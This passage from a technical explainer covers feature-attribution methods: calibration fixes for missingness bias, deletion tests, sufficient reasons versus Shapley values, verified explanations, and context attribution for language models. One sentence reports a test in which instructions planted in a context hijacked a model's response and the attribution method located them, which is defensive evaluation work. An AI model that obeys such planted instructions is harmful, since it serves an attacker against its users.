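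1. Run f on clean inputs and record the class it predicts for each.
2. Hide a given fraction of each input at random, fill the gaps, and run f again. This gives a list z of raw class scores, called logits, which the model normally converts into probabilities.
3. Fit an affine map, R(z) = Wz + b. Each corrected score is a weighted sum of all the original scores plus a constant.
4. Choose W and b to minimise the cross-entropy between the corrected prediction and the class recorded in step 1. Cross-entropy is large when the prediction gives that class a low probability.
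5. Repeat for other fractions. When explaining a prediction, apply the map fitted for the fraction closest to the one hidden.

With m classes, the map has m² + m adjustable numbers, so four classes need only 20. The fitting problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a local solution that is worse than the best one. In the researchers' tests, fitting took at most five seconds.

They tested MCal on medical data, using a vision transformer for images, the language model Llama 3.1 8B for exam questions, and XGBoost for tables. They replaced hidden parts of the images with black patches, hidden parts of the questions with a placeholder word, and hidden table values with column averages. The table gives the missingness bias in nats, averaged over the fractions hidden. "Built-in support" means that the model blocked attention to the hidden parts or, for XGBoost, treated them as missing values.

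| Data | No correction | Retraining | Built-in support | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue images | 0.187 | 0.022 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA questions | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA questions | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
| Intensive care records | 0.117 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.0050 |
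| Breast cancer table | 0.102 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| Fetal heart table | 0.106 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

MCal had the lowest bias on every dataset except the brain scans, where retraining did better. Its accuracy was similar to the uncorrected model's. The comparison with retraining favored MCal, because MCal used a separate map for each fraction while one retrained model had to handle all of them. With a single map, MCal usually did worse than retraining. The constant b also makes the average corrected probability of each class match that class's frequency among the clean predictions used for fitting, which nearly guarantees a low score on this measure.

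Built-in support for missing inputs did much worse than the results from Jain and colleagues suggest. On the brain scans, blocking attention to the hidden patches gave more bias than painting them black. One possible reason is that a tumour may occupy only a few patches, whereas a dog can be recognised from many of its parts. Hiding the tumour then rightly changes the prediction, but the measure counts this change as bias. XGBoost's built-in treatment of missing values doubled the bias on the breast cancer table, perhaps because a model can't learn to handle them from a table that has few or none.

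On the brain scans, the patches that LIME and SHAP ranked highest also preserved more of the model's confidence when shown alone after the correction than before it. Sridhar and colleagues also applied the correction to GPT-4o-mini on a few medical questions. In one about the side effects of cancer drugs, it increased the importance of "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a typical sign of poisoning by one of the drugs. They note that clinicians would still have to check whether such explanations are better.

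In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) warn that changing a model's outputs freely can distort the behaviour we wanted to explain. Their method, ReCalX, divides all the logits by one positive number that depends on the fraction of features hidden. This changes the model's confidence but never the order of the classes.

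ReCalX aims for calibration, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. It reduced ResNet-50's largest calibration error from 0.418 to 0.013 when hidden pixels were set to zero. A single divisor fitted on unaltered images reduced this error only to 0.181, and it raised a vision transformer's error from 0.262 to 0.306. ReCalX also led to better rankings of inputs. On a table of electricity data, removing the three highest-ranked inputs and retraining the model raised its error by 33%, compared with 24% when the ranking came from uncorrected outputs.

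Because ReCalX preserves the order of the classes, it can't correct a model that answers "crossword" for a half-hidden flatworm. It can only make that answer less confident. MCal can change the answer, but the corrected model is then further from the original. Decker and colleagues fit ReCalX to the true labels, so its corrected outputs estimate how likely each class really is, while MCal is fitted to recover what f predicted from the full input.

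### When the decisive evidence is hidden

MCal's training target is the class f predicted before anything was hidden, even if the hidden part was the only evidence for that class. The effect depends on what the rest of the input shows, although this target seems to imply that the prediction should stay the same without its evidence.

Suppose f predicts "tumour" for 60 of 100 brain scans, and we then black out the patch where a tumour would appear in all 100. The rest of each scan contains no evidence either way, and f now predicts "no tumour" every time. MCal's target is still "tumour" for 60 of the scans, but nothing in the outputs distinguishes those 60 from the others. The cross-entropy is therefore lowest when the corrected probability of a tumour is 0.6 for every scan, which is sensible because f predicted "tumour" for 60% of them before the patch was hidden. The bias measure falls from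 ln(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats, to 0.51 rather than to zero, because "tumour" is now the likelier class for all 100 scans.

The 0.6 is right only for patients like those used to fit the map. If f finds tumours in 1% of the scans at a screening clinic, the map will still return 0.6 when we hide the patch. The map also receives how much of the scan is hidden, but not where. If f gives the same scores when we hide an empty corner as when we hide a tumour, both cases get the same correction, although hiding the corner removed no evidence.

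The target also doesn't reflect f's confidence, so a clean prediction of 0.55 counts the same as one of 0.99. For complete inputs, the fit keeps improving as the map scales up the logits, which pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. The lender's score of 0.8 would move towards 1, breaking the full-information condition. We can avoid this by leaving complete inputs uncorrected, but then part of the difference between the predictions for a complete and a partial input comes from correcting only the partial one.

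### An artefact or a fact about the model?

Sridhar and colleagues describe missingness bias as a superficial artefact of the model's outputs, because a simple map can remove most of it. The bias is therefore easy to correct, but the uncorrected answers still come from the model. When ResNet-50 returns "crossword puzzle" for a picture with black squares, it gives the same answer it would give if a damaged camera had produced that picture.

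Hase and colleagues accept part of this point. They write that for a single trained model, it is clear why its confidence changed, because we replaced some of the inputs. Asking what the model would have done if it had been trained on such inputs is asking about a different model. Their reason for avoiding unfamiliar inputs is instead that the resulting explanation doesn't tell people what they expect to learn from it.

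People expect an explanation to show what a model has learned to treat as evidence. Suppose we train BERT to judge the sentiment of single words and then explain a prediction by replacing the word with a placeholder. The training examples never included the placeholder, so the model's output for it depends largely on arbitrary choices, such as the random initial weights. Every explanation still uses that output. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned".

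This argument applies better to the placeholder than to the crossword. ImageNet contains crosswords, and a grid of black squares resembles one, so ResNet-50's answer probably reflects something it learned from the data. That answer shows how the model treats black squares, but it doesn't help explain why the model recognised a flatworm. Training several copies of the model with different random seeds can help separate the two cases. If the copies' predictions match on clean inputs but differ on filled-in ones, the predictions on filled-in inputs are unlikely to reflect anything the copies learned from the data.

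Measuring a model's response to black squares is the right way to find out how it will cope with damaged images, but that response is a source of error when explaining which parts of an intact image supported a prediction. Someone who controls the model can also use its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs to make explanations deliberately misleading.

### How far an explanation can move

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves limits on how much an explanation can change when the input or the model changes slightly. If f's output changes by at most L per unit of distance between two inputs, the same limit applies to F for every set of visible inputs when hidden ones are filled in with baseline values or marginal imputation.

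With conditional imputation, the limit rises to L + 2BM, where B is the largest absolute value that f can return and M limits how fast the distribution of the hidden inputs changes as the visible ones change. If the inputs are independent, M is zero. For two normally distributed inputs with standard deviation 1, M is about 0.68 at a correlation of 0.6 and 5.0 at a correlation of 0.99. If L and B are both 1, the limit rises from 1 to about 2.4 at the lower correlation and 11 at the higher one. Strong dependence can make conditional explanations sensitive because a small change in a visible input can imply a large change in a hidden one.

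Changes to the model have the opposite pattern. Suppose two models differ by at most ε on realistic inputs, and a share Q of the filled-in inputs is realistic. Then their partial-information predictions differ by at most

εQ + 2B(1 − Q).

With exact conditional imputation, every completed input is realistic, so Q is 1 and the limit is ε. With the other imputation methods, Q may be much lower. If ε is 0.01, B is 1 and 5% of the filled-in inputs are unrealistic, the limit rises from 0.01 to about 0.11. This quantifies Frye and colleagues' objection to marginal imputation.

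For Shapley values, these limits are larger by another factor of 2√d, where d is the number of features. For an image with 196 patches, the factor is 28, so a change of up to 0.01 in every partial-information prediction could move the list of scores by a distance of up to 0.28.

Lin and colleagues call their limits conservative. For instance, probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so we can replace 2B with 1 in the example above, which reduces the limit from 0.11 to 0.06. In their experiments, penalizing large weights during training, which tends to lower L, made the explanations more stable. But this doesn't remove missingness bias, because blacking out a patch is a large change to the image, so the output can change a lot even if L is small. The limits for conditional imputation also assume we can calculate it exactly.

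### Why deletion tests favour matching fills

Deletion tests without retraining are still common. They usually record the model's output for the original class after each removal and calculate the area under the resulting curve. If the most important inputs are removed first, a smaller area counts as better.

As the blurred baseline in the comparison by Sturmfels and colleagues suggested, such a test favours attributions that use its own fill. Suppose the probability of "dog" depends on two patches as follows (the numbers are invented):

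| Patches hidden | Black fill | Grey fill |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A and B | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If we score each patch by how far the output falls when we hide it, patch A ranks first with black fill and patch B ranks first with grey fill. In a deletion test with black fill, where a lower area is better, removing A first gives an area of 0.35 and removing B first gives 0.55. With grey fill, removing B first gives 0.45 and removing A first gives 0.60. Each ranking does better in the test that uses its own fill, because the first step of the test measures the same fall in output that produced the ranking. The test therefore can't show which fill better represents missing information.

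This may matter in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026), which compares attribution methods for models that outline objects in images. The method that scores regions by intervening on them did best on the deletion test, while a gradient method was faster and more stable. The deletion test also intervenes on regions, so it is likely to favour the first method, though that method may also be more faithful to the model.

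*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes how masking isolated pixels can make an image unlike the training data, so the model's output falls for reasons other than lost information. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) tries to correct for this by multiplying the output at each step by a score for how typical the altered image is. But atypical images then add less to the area under the output curve, and a smaller area counts as better, so the correction can improve a method's score for producing such images.

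Some newer papers repeat the test with different fills. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) defines the test with zeros, equal weights and the training average as replacements. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses both the average colour and the noisy averages of neighbouring pixels that Rong and colleagues proposed. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) generates a new version of the input without the content in question, and compares the effect with that of deleting the same amount at random. If a method ranks first with every fill, a match between its own fill and the test's can't entirely explain its ranking.

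## Predictions that must hold whatever the hidden inputs are

Every filling rule so far returns a single number, which a different rule can change. We can avoid choosing stand-ins by considering every possible completion of the visible inputs and listing the outputs:

F(x_S) = { f(x_S, z) : z is any possible combination of hidden values }.

The result is a set. If it contains one output, the hidden inputs can't change the prediction. If it contains several, the visible inputs leave the prediction open. Under the lender's approval rule, the approved applicant (1, 1) and the refused applicant (0, 1) get these sets:

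| Visible inputs | Applicant (1, 1) | Applicant (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| none | {0, 1} | {0, 1} |
| income | {0, 1} | {0} |
| savings | {0, 1} | {0, 1} |
| income and savings | {1} | {0} |

A high income leaves both outcomes open because savings could still be low. A low income guarantees a refusal whatever the savings are.

Set-valued predictions meet both conditions from the earlier sections. Two applicants with the same visible inputs have the same possible completions, so they get the same set. When nothing is hidden, the only completion is x, so the set contains just f(x). Revealing another input can only rule out completions, so the set never grows.

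### Sufficient reasons

A set of visible inputs is sufficient if it guarantees the output f(x) under every completion. A sufficient reason, or abductive explanation, is a sufficient set from which we can't remove any input without losing the guarantee. For applicant (1, 1), the only sufficient reason is income and savings together, and for (0, 1) it is income alone. Applicant (0, 0) has two sufficient reasons, income alone and savings alone, because a low value of either guarantees a refusal.

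Sufficient reasons for the same prediction can differ in size. Suppose another lender refuses anyone who has been bankrupt, and anyone with both low income and low savings. For an applicant with all three problems, the bankruptcy is one sufficient reason, and low income together with low savings is another. Neither would still be sufficient if we dropped an input from it, but only the first uses the fewest inputs possible.

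A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of inputs that can change the prediction. Unlike a counterfactual explanation, it doesn't give their new values. For (1, 1), income alone is one contrastive explanation and savings alone is another. Every sufficient reason shares at least one input with every contrastive explanation, because otherwise the prediction could change while the supposedly sufficient inputs stayed fixed.

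### Predictions from incomplete records

Set-valued predictions also apply to records that are actually missing values. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (Béjar, Morgado and colleagues, 2023) allows each input to be "unspecified". The prediction for an incomplete record is the set of all classes that could result from filling in the missing values. A solver can find this set without listing every completion, by checking for each class whether any completion leads to it.

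Their example is a decision tree that diagnoses dengue fever from six measurements and has four possible answers, from "dengue probable" to "non-dengue probable". One patient's record lacks a temperature and a count of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. The other four values leave two possible answers, both on the dengue side. The platelet count together with either the total white cell count or the haematocrit (the proportion of red cells in the blood) is enough to guarantee this. A doctor who only needs to know whether dengue is at least likely would not need the missing measurements.

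The user can also choose a broader set of acceptable answers, which often allows a shorter explanation. In a test on student grades, the tree checked six inputs on the way to its prediction, but one of them alone guaranteed a grade of at least 14. The set must still exclude at least one class. If an applicant has a high income and blank savings, both approval and refusal are possible, so there is nothing to explain. Béjar and colleagues prove that finding an explanation is no harder for incomplete records than for complete ones.

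This approach needs a list of possible records, but not their probabilities. In the lending data, 10% of applicants have a low income and high savings. If that combination were impossible, high savings would imply a high income, and savings alone would be a sufficient reason to approve (1, 1). A single possible record with a different prediction removes the guarantee, however rare that record is. Béjar and colleagues let the user exclude impossible records with constraints, which serve the same purpose as the database rules in RelShap.

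### Allowing some exceptions

A guarantee without exceptions may require so many inputs that the explanation is hard to read. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) defines a weaker version, in which S is δ-sufficient if

Pr[ f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S ] ≥ δ,

where z is a record drawn from a chosen distribution. For applicant (1, 1), income alone leads to approval with probability 0.8, because 80% of high earners have high savings. It therefore passes a threshold of 0.75 and fails one of 0.9.

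Under the relaxation, we must again choose a distribution for the hidden inputs. If we draw savings without regard to income, the probability is 0.5, and income meets neither threshold. The choice between marginal and conditional imputation therefore affects which inputs count as an explanation, as well as their scores.

Another difference is that making an input visible can weaken a probabilistic guarantee. For example, the lender refuses applicant (1, 0). The probability of a refusal is 0.6 with nothing visible, but falls to 0.2 once the high income is visible. At a threshold of 0.6, the empty set passes but income alone fails. An algorithm therefore has to allow for the possibility that adding inputs to a set that passes will make it fail.

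*Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that this definition covers both strict sufficient reasons and the sets sought by Anchors, a method that samples altered inputs to find conditions under which a prediction nearly always stays the same. Finding the best set exactly is hard for the complexity class NP^PP, which combines a search over candidate sets with a counting problem for each one. Exact computation is unlikely to be practical in general, according to *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022).

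### The logic-based case against Shapley values

With whole-row imputation, the Shapley values for the refused applicant (0, 1) were −0.45 for low income and 0.05 for high savings. But low income guarantees the refusal, and savings belong to no sufficient reason. In the logic-based literature, an input is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues that nonzero scores for irrelevant inputs, and zero scores for relevant ones, can mislead decision-makers.

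Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give an example where an irrelevant input has the largest score. Their decision tree has four binary inputs. It returns 1 if the first input is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and returns 0 otherwise. They explain its output for (0, 0, 0, 0), which is 0. The last three zeros guarantee this output, so the first input is irrelevant. If all input combinations are equally likely, the first input still scores 0.172, while the others score −0.120 each.

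The first input scores so highly because the tree can return 1 only when that input is 0. Learning its value while everything else is hidden doubles F from 3/16 to 3/8. Learning it when the other three are already known does not change F. One could defend the positive score by saying that this input made an output of 1 more likely, although other inputs prevented it. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because the first input plays no role in keeping the output at 0 or changing it to 1.

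To find out how common such rankings are, they checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary inputs. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in at least one of the function's 16 cases. Across all functions, this happened in about 10% of cases. An irrelevant input had the largest score in at least one case for 1.9% of the functions, and in 0.16% of all cases. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misleading rankings also occur in functions with more inputs.

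Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, give an even smaller example:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

For the case (1, 1), the first input alone guarantees the output 3. With all rows equally likely, F is 2.5 with nothing visible, 3 with the first input visible, 3.5 with the second visible and 3 with both. The Shapley values are therefore

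φ₁ = ½(3 − 2.5) + ½(3 − 3.5) = 0 and φ₂ = ½(3.5 − 2.5) + ½(3 − 3) = 0.5.

The input that determines the prediction gets nothing, and the irrelevant one gets all the credit.

This example depends on treating the outputs as quantities. If 0, 3 and 4 are only names for classes, their average has no meaning. We could instead explain whether the output is class 3, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The first input then scores 0.5 and the second 0, as the critics would want. If the outputs are real amounts, the first input's original score of zero is easier to defend. Setting that input to 1 raises the output from 0 to 3 in one case and lowers it from 4 to 3 in another, and the two effects cancel in the Shapley calculation.

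Recoding doesn't help with the four-input tree, whose outputs are already 0 and 1. The critics have also extended their argument to models with numerical outputs, in papers including *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026). For such models, a set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them keeps the output close enough to the original, and the user has to decide how close that is.

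### Are the two methods answering the same question?

One reply is that sufficient reasons and Shapley values measure different things, so disagreement between them proves nothing. Huang and Marques-Silva answer that they can't imagine an interpretation of the scores that would not be misleading in their examples. They also quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's claim that an input with no influence on the prediction gets a score of zero.

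Their examples show that we can't read a Shapley ranking as a ranking of what guarantees a prediction. But an input that is irrelevant to one prediction can still affect others. In the four-input tree, for instance, changing the first input alters the output for (0, 1, 0, 0). The Shapley value counts such effects because they matter while the other inputs are hidden.

A published decision tree for diagnosing meningitis shows why someone might want this information. For one patient, the tree's positive diagnosis follows from age together with either of two other inputs. The absence of petechiae, small red spots on the skin, is irrelevant to this diagnosis but scores −0.143, larger in magnitude than the 0.045 for each of those two inputs. The score is negative because petechiae alone guarantee a positive diagnosis in another patient, so their absence counts as evidence against the disease even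 though it can't change this patient's diagnosis. An irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in 151 of the tree's 768 cases.

Changing the filling rule doesn't settle the dispute either. These examples use uniform draws, but the same problem occurs for applicant (0, 1) when hidden inputs are filled from whole rows. Conditional imputation gives savings, which is irrelevant, even more credit, 0.2. Zero fill gives both inputs a credit of 0, including the only relevant one. Huang and Marques-Silva report that in their first experiments, fixed baselines produced misleading rankings more often than averaging did.

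The critics have since turned to repairing the Shapley value. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) keeps the formula but changes the function F it is applied to, which gives a version of the Shapley–Shubik index, a measure of voting power. In a vote, a group either wins or loses. If a set of inputs "wins" when it is sufficient for the prediction, income and savings each score 0.5 for applicant (1, 1), and for (0, 1) income scores 1 and savings score 0. Marques-Silva's 2026 conference talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, also covers the theory and practice of "correcting" Shapley values.

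The repaired score is hard to compute in general. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier. Computing a score that is zero for exactly the irrelevant inputs would also tell us which inputs are relevant, so it must be at least as hard.

### Finding sufficient reasons in neural networks

Finding one sufficient reason is easier than deciding whether a given input belongs to any of them. We start with every input visible and try hiding them one at a time. If the remaining visible inputs still guarantee the output, we leave that input hidden. Otherwise we make it visible again. For applicant (0, 1), we can hide savings but must then keep income visible. One pass is enough, because hiding more inputs can never restore a lost guarantee. The result can depend on the order in which we try the inputs. For (0,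 0), we hide whichever input we try first and keep the other.

Checking whether any values of the hidden inputs would change the prediction is quick for a decision tree but NP-complete for a neural network, and an image of 784 pixels needs up to 784 such checks. Methods for images therefore usually let the hidden pixels vary only slightly from their actual values, for example by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

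Restricting hidden pixels to within 0.05 of their original values breaks the invariance condition. A hidden black pixel can range from 0 to 0.05 and a hidden white one from 0.95 to 1, so the range reveals the pixel's value. With the pixels in the resulting explanation held fixed, small changes to the other pixels can't change the prediction. But those fixed pixels might not be enough to guarantee the prediction if the rest of the image were unknown.

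*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the checks by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network returns a range that always contains the original network's output, so any set sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If a check fails, the algorithm tests the apparent counterexample on the original network. If it doesn't hold there, the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. The method cut the average time from 208 to 122 seconds for MNIST digits, and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for photographs of traffic signs.

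Anchors took about a second or less per image, but its sets were truly sufficient for only 25% of the digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Anchors is designed to find sets that usually preserve the prediction, so it may still have met its own target, but its sets don't guarantee that the prediction will hold, even under small changes.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calculates bounds on how much groups of pixels can affect the output, which lets it discard many pixels at once. The bounds are conservative, so an explanation may include unnecessary pixels. On a small traffic-sign network, FAME took 7 seconds per image, compared with 185 seconds for the earlier method VeriX+, and found slightly smaller explanations. It also handled a CIFAR-10 network with five convolutional layers, on which exact methods ran out of time or memory. Its main search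 on that network took about 32 minutes per image, and the full procedure discarded an average of 241 of the 1,024 pixels, leaving about three-quarters of the image in the explanation.

The largest network in these studies has seven layers, 17 million parameters and 230,000 activations, the non-linear units that make verification difficult. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, allowed 60 seconds per check. The standard definition keeps a pixel in the explanation whenever the verifier can't show that it is safe to vary. Explaining a CIFAR-10 image under this definition took more than seven hours. The verifier never found a change that altered the prediction, so every pixel in the explanation was there because a check had timed out.

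De Palma and colleagues instead sort the pixels into three groups: those that can safely vary, those for which the verifier has found a change that alters the prediction, and those it couldn't resolve. Later checks let the unresolved pixels vary too, which makes it easier to find changes that alter the prediction.

| Method | Network | Largest change to a hidden pixel (scale 0 to 1) | Time per image |
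|---|---|---|---|
| FAME | small traffic-sign network | 0.01 | 7 seconds |
| FAME | CIFAR-10, five convolutional layers | 0.008 | 32 minutes |
| Three groups | MNIST, 230,000 activations | 0.25 | 74 minutes |
| Three groups | CIFAR-10, 230,000 activations | 0.063 | 109 minutes |

The times come from different computers, and those in the last two rows are averages over only three images. The largest network had also been trained to resist small changes, so an ordinary network of the same size may be harder to verify.

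For the MNIST digits, the explanations contained an average of 457 of the 784 pixels, but the verifier had found a prediction-altering change for only 207 of them. De Palma and colleagues highlight these pixels separately. In one example, the highlighted pixels showed a recognisable way to turn the digit into another one, while the standard explanation covered too much of the image to be useful.

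## Hiding parts of a language model's prompt

A lender's model requires a value for income, but a language model accepts text of any length. We can therefore test whether a sentence in a document influenced an answer by deleting the sentence and running the model again, without putting anything in its place.

A user gives a language model a query and a context, such as a few news articles. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) splits the context into sources, usually sentences, and scores how much each one contributed to the response, a task the paper calls context attribution. This differs from finding sentences that support the response. If the model misreads a sentence and answers wrongly, the misread sentence should get a high score even though no sentence supports the answer.

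### What deletion changes

Deletion satisfies the invariance condition, because two documents that differ only in the deleted sentence become the same text. But deleting a sentence can change the meaning of those that remain. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. If we delete the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John, and the text now claims that John sometimes visits San Francisco.

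Deletion can also change what the user seems to be asking for. If the user asks for a summary of a one-sentence article and we delete that sentence, the model may respond with a request for the article. The original summary then becomes very unlikely, but partly because the task has changed.

Deletion also moves all the later text forward. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by blocking the model's attention to the hidden tokens and leaving the others at their original positions. This leaves a gap whose size depends on the length of the hidden passage, so two prompts with the same visible text can get different outputs if one hides five tokens and the other hides fifty. This slightly violates the invariance condition.

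### Placeholders and sampled words

Earlier work hid single words from text classifiers, often by replacing them with a padding token coded as zero. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* that this can be misleading. A classifier gave the review "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with padding lowered this to 0.890, which cuts the odds by a factor of almost six and makes the comma seem like strong evidence of a positive review.

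To fix this, they had BERT list the words that could fill the gap, ran the classifier on each version, and averaged the results, weighted by BERT's probabilities. Replacing the comma with "not" lowers the prediction to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002, so it hardly affects the average. This is conditional imputation, with BERT supplying the distribution.

Across 500 explanations, words that human annotators had labelled neutral got an average score of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with padding. The method also did better on a deletion test, but that test favoured it by also replacing words with BERT's suggestions.

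Hase and colleagues later found that plausible words lowered accuracy more than placeholders did. The two results may be compatible, because Hase and colleagues hid up to 80% of the tokens. Kim and colleagues stopped at 20%, since BERT's guesses get worse when it has less text.

These methods can hide whole sentences too, but each has its own drawback:

| Method | What the model receives | Main difficulty |
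|---|---|---|
| Deletion | the text without the sentence | other sentences can change meaning |
| Blocked attention | the other tokens at their old positions | the gap reveals the hidden length |
| Placeholder | a marker where the sentence was | the model may react to the marker |
| Sampled replacement | another plausible sentence | the new sentence makes its own claims |

Suppose the hidden sentence is "The museum opens at nine." A plausible replacement is "The museum opens at ten", which would lead the model to a different answer. We can sample many replacements to estimate how the model would respond if the document had a sentence there but we didn't know what it was. Deleting the sentence shows how the model would respond without it, which is usually what someone deciding which documents to give a model wants to know.

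### The probability of the response

A language model that picks its words at random can answer the same prompt differently each time, and we can't subtract one text from another. Context attribution therefore holds the actual response fixed and measures how probable it is under different prompts. Let R be the response, with tokens r₁, …, r_m, and let Q be the query. If C_S is the context with only the sources in S kept, then

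F(C_S) = log p(R | C_S, Q) = Σ log p(r_i | C_S, Q, r₁, …, r_{i−1}).

We don't need to generate anything new. Running the model once on the prompt followed by the response gives every term in the sum.

The full-information condition now applies to a probability instead of a text. With nothing deleted, F must equal the log-probability the model assigned to its response given the whole prompt. Deletion meets this condition automatically because the same model calculates both numbers. Running the model again on the same prompt may produce a different response, but the probability of the original response stays the same.

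This quantity depends on the exact wording of the answer. If removing a sentence from the prompt makes the model write "9 a.m." instead of "nine", the log-probability of "nine" falls even though the new answer is equally correct.

The response can also reveal what we have hidden. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that states a man's year of birth, 1990, and then his age, 34. To explain only the age, we measure its probability given the statement of the year. Deleting the source for the year from the prompt then has little effect on that probability, because the year is still in the response.

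### One fact stated twice

The simplest score for source i is the leave-one-out score,

log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without s_i, Q).

Suppose a document gives the museum's opening time in two sentences, and the model answers correctly. The probabilities of its response, invented for this example, are:

| Sentences kept | Probability of the response | Log-odds | Probability according to a linear fit |
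|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.98 | 3.89 | 0.99 |
| either one | 0.96 | 3.18 | 0.88 |
| neither | 0.10 | −2.20 | 0.26 |

Each sentence has a leave-one-out score of ln(0.98/0.96), or 0.02. Removing both sentences lowers the log-probability by 2.28. As with "1 OR 1", removing one input at a time understates the importance of both.

ContextCite instead works like LIME. It deletes random sets of sources, keeping each with probability ½, and uses the weights of a linear fit to the log-odds of the response as scores. In this example, fitting all four combinations equally gives each sentence a weight of

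½ × (3.89 − 3.18) + ½ × (3.18 + 2.20) = 3.04.

On the same log-odds scale, the leave-one-out score is only 0.71. The fitted weight is larger because it includes cases where the other sentence is already gone. But the last column shows that the linear model exaggerates the effect of losing one sentence. It predicts a fall from 0.99 to 0.88, while the actual fall is from 0.98 to 0.96. The leave-one-out scores are accurate for single deletions, though the fitted weights correctly indicate that the fact matters.

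More copies also make the fitted model less reliable. If five sentences state the same fact and any one of them is enough, a given copy matters only when the other four are missing. Its average effect is 1/16 of the total, compared with 1/5 for a Shapley value. All five copies are missing in only one of 32 random deletions on average, and 32 is the smallest number of deletions that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used in their main tests. They suspected that repeated information would make the linear model fail, and suggested setting aside a few deletions to check its predictions.

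ContextCite needs so few runs because most responses depend on only a few sentences. It fits the weights with LASSO, which sets many of them to zero. If k of the d sources matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly as k log d. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the same design to score individual tokens. However, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the linear model predicted the effects of deleting single words less well than the effects of deleting sentences, perhaps because words depend on each other more.

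The ContextCite paper compared its method with attention weights, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out scores on question answering and news summaries, using Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Even with 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat the other methods at predicting the effects of random deletions and at finding sources whose removal together made the response less likely. In a separate test with instructions planted in the context to hijack the response, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

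### Reducing the number of runs

A leave-one-out score for every source takes one run per source, plus one for the full context. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine several ways to reduce the cost:

- **Reusing calculations.** The text before a deleted sentence is unchanged, so the model can reuse its stored results for that part. This halves the work in theory and made the method 1.6 times as fast in practice.
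- **Removing paragraphs first.** The method scores whole paragraphs, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and scores only their sentences.
- **Using a smaller model.** A small model from the same family calculates the probability of the large model's response.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, the scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The scores of a 1-billion-parameter model still had a correlation of 0.88. Combining the techniques made attribution more than 300 times as fast.

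The smaller model is a surrogate, so its probability for the full prompt may differ from the original model's. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested a method that uses the surrogate only to discard unimportant sources, then scores the rest with the original model.

Scoring paragraphs first relies on a paragraph's effect being close to the sum of its sentences' effects. On HotpotQA, the two had a correlation of 0.97. The museum example would be an exception if both sentences were in one paragraph, because their scores sum to 0.04 but the effect of removing the paragraph would be 2.28.

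Liaw and colleagues ask what minimum number of runs is needed. They give each token a weight w_i that varies continuously from 0 (fully visible) to 1 (hidden), and treat the log-probability as a smooth function of all the weights. A Taylor series describes this function near the full prompt. Its first-order terms give the effect of slightly hiding each token, and its higher-order terms describe curvature and interactions.

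Their result requires the function to be *stable*, which means that the higher-order terms shrink quickly:

‖T_r‖ ≤ α(B)/B^r for every B > 0 and r ≥ 1,

where ‖T_r‖ is the combined size of the coefficients of order r and α(B) doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. Their algorithm then estimates every leave-one-out value to within an error proportional to ε using on the order of

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

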